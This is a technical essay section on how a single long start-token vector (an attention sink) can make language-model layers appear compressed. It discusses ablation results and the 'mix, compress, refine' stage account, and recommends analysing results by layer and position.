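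### How one vector can make a whole layer look compressed

Researchers often describe a layer with a single statistic calculated from the vectors at all its positions. One such statistic is anisotropy, the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the strongest direction. Another is entropy, which measures how evenly that total is spread over different directions:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

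where $p_j$ is the share along direction *j*, and the directions are those given by the singular value decomposition of the matrix of vectors. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate, and researchers then call the layer compressed.

One long vector is enough to produce this result. Suppose a layer has 1,000 vectors at right angles to each other, one with a norm of 100 and 999 with a norm of 1. The squared norms sum to 100² + 999 = 10,999, and the long vector accounts for 10,000 of that, or about 91%.

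| Vectors included | Anisotropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vectors of norm 1 | 0.1% | 9.97 bits |
| One of norm 100 and 999 of norm 1 | 91% | 1.34 bits |
| The same layer without the long vector | 0.1% | 9.96 bits |

By either measure, the layer in the second row is highly compressed. Yet 999 of its 1,000 vectors are as varied as before.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that this happens whenever one vector is long enough. They wanted to explain compression valleys, the drop in entropy that researchers had found in the middle layers of many language models. If $x_0$ is the vector at the start token, the anisotropy $p_1$ satisfies

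$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{\|x_0\|^2}{\sum_{i \ne 0}\|x_i\|^2}$$

Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with $x_0$. The proof is that the direction of $x_0$ captures all of $x_0$ and a fraction α of the rest, and the strongest direction must capture at least as much of the total. In the example, α is 0 and *c* is about 10, which gives 91% again.

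Real start tokens can be more extreme. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the start token's norm jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If its norm is 1,000 times that of each of 999 other tokens, it accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared norm.

Across models, changes in this norm from layer to layer had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, which the inequality makes almost inevitable. The correlation with the strength of the attention sink was 0.58. This is an empirical finding, because the inequality doesn't involve attention.

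### Removing the long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the models. They removed what the MLP adds to the vector at the start token, only in the layers where that vector becomes very long, and left every other position alone. In Llama-3-8B, they had to do this only in the first layer:

| | Unchanged | Start token's MLP output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the compressed layers | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
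| Share of heads with a sink at the start token | 85–100% | 0% |
| Norm of the start token | at least 100 times that of other tokens | at most twice that of other tokens |

A change at a single position therefore removed both the compression and the sinks. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B needed the same change in several layers, and each layer contributed part of the effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, including cases where the sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

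The same result raises a question about the first stage proposed by Lad and colleagues. They found that models collapse without their first layer, and take this as evidence that the layer has a special role in preparing tokens. But in GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP also starts the attention sink, and setting massive activations to zero can ruin a language model. Part of the collapse may therefore come from damage at one position. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pythia models also collapsed, and in Pythia 410M the main increase in the start token's norm comes only at layer 5. Deleting the first layer everywhere except at the start token would separate the effect of damaging that position from the effect of losing token preparation.

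### Mix, compress and refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built their own stage account on these findings:

| Phase | Depth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Heads spread their attention over many tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | The start token has a very long vector, many heads attend to it, and entropy is low |
| Refine | 85–100% | The other vectors grow until the norms are similar, and heads attend sharply to particular tokens, such as the previous one |

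The depths are approximate, and in some models the first phase lasts only one layer. Unusually, all tokens in Gemma 7B start with long vectors, and the model reaches the middle phase as the vectors of the other tokens shrink.

This account is already partly about positions, because the boundaries between stages depend on how one token compares with the rest. One advantage is that researchers can measure those boundaries directly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that, in each model they studied, the start token's norm jumped at the same layer for every input. The layer where the attention sink forms may vary more, since Yang and Song found that it depended on the prompt in Qwen3.

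The name of the middle phase is more questionable. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think that the middle layers keep the main ideas of a text in a few directions and discard redundant detail. Low entropy doesn't show this, because in their experiment it came from the start token, which can't contain a compressed version of the text that follows it. The other vectors may be compressed too, but researchers would have to leave out the start token to find out.

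The same problem affects their explanation of why the middle layers are good for classifying texts. Across 32 embedding tasks, which use a model's vectors to sort or compare texts, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the models, where it was 10–20% better than in early or late layers. They suggest that compression helps. But whatever distinguishes one text from another must come from the other positions, and we can learn almost nothing about those from the entropy of the whole layer. Compression and performance peak at similar depths, but this is only weak evidence that they are connected.

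They also say that models stop mixing information between positions in the middle phase. This can only be true on average. At the usual threshold of 0.3, a head with a sink can still place up to 70% of its attention on other tokens. A head can also attend to the sink at most positions and read important information at a few. For example, the countdown heads move information between positions at layer 18 of an 80-layer model, which is just inside the middle phase.

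Some statistics about a whole layer reflect more than one long vector. Yang and Song found that the spread of the vectors changes before sinks form, and this change helped them predict how soon a sink would appear. It raised the average precision of their predictions to 0.913, from 0.857 with attention alone, and simple measures of extreme activations did not explain most of this gain.

### Do the stages survive?

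Stages can be accurate as descriptions of averages even if some positions differ, and this is a fair reading of Lad and colleagues. But averages are least informative about rare cases, and positions that store information for later may be rare. Someone who wants to know how a model counts to the end of a sentence needs to know about "-word", even if the other tokens are typical.

Another option is to limit the stages to the position that produces the answer. No other position attends to it before the next token appears, so its computation serves only to predict that token, and a sequence of stages seems natural there. Lad and colleagues used only the last token of each text when they compared the vectors of different layers and found blocks of similar layers. The drawback is that this account leaves out earlier processing at other positions. For example, it can include the answer position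 getting the target length at layer 18, but not how that length came to be stored at another token.

The model can also use one position for two purposes at once. At "-word", it predicts the next token of the prompt, probably "sentence", and may go through all four stages to do so. The same vector also holds the target length for later use. The four stages would then correctly describe the prediction but not the storage.

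The steps of a computation can stay in order across layers even when the computation spreads over many positions. When DeepSeek V3 worked on equations with filler dots, the intermediate values kept their order from lower to higher layers while spreading across the dots. The architecture guarantees some of this order, but it doesn't guarantee that the same kind of step always happens at the same depth, as an account of layers as stages requires.

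These replies leave open a weak conclusion, that we need position as well as layer to describe what a model does, and a strong one, that models have no stages at all.

| Premise | Weak conclusion | Strong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each band of layers has one job | Not needed | Needed, as the only acceptable meaning of "stage" |
| Different positions do different jobs at the same layer | Enough if true in some cases | Must be true so widely that no typical order remains |
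| Information waits at one position for many layers | Enough if true in some cases | Not enough, because waiting doesn't change the order of the steps |

The weak conclusion is well supported, since either of the last two premises is enough for it. The countdown experiments alone establish that a model can store information and use it later. The conclusion also doesn't depend on how strictly a stage is defined.

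Storage across positions doesn't show that layers have no stages. One exception would refute the claim that every layer has exactly one job, but hardly anyone who has studied the question defends that claim. To show that there are no stages even on average, researchers would have to explain away the regularities that Lad and colleagues found in 16 models from five families. For example, neurons that promote particular tokens begin to appear around the midpoint of the models. Lad and colleagues identified these neurons from the models' weights, so a long vector at the start token can't have created that pattern.

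### Reporting results by layer and position

Researchers should report results by layer and position, and check whether they still hold without the sinks. Tokens with the same role rarely have the same index in different prompts, so it makes sense to group them by role, such as "the number", "the closing delimiter" or "the answer position". The choice of groups can change the conclusion, as it did when Chauhan and colleagues tested full stops and question marks separately in GPT-2.

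Researchers can also limit an intervention to some positions, for example by deleting a layer only at delimiters, only at the answer, or everywhere except at the sinks. If the middle layers are robust at most positions but not at delimiters, deleting a layer at every position would hide the difference.

A statistic such as entropy should be calculated without the sinks, but the sinks should stay in the model, since removing them could damage everything else. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly ignored their probe's readings at the first token, which were abnormally high. Leaving out the first token isn't always enough, because some models develop secondary sinks much later in a text, as Wong and colleagues found. A safer method is to look for unusually long vectors and heavily attended positions in each layer separately.

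These checks can affect practical choices. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search for the best layer of Evo, a model trained on DNA, to take vectors from. At layer 11, some tokens' norms rise sharply, the first token becomes more dominant and the layer looks compressed. The paper recommends layer 10, partly for this reason. If the compression disappears when the longest vectors are left out, it is a poor reason to avoid layer 11. The paper's other reasons could still favor layer 10, including numerical precision, since very long vectors are a real problem for it.
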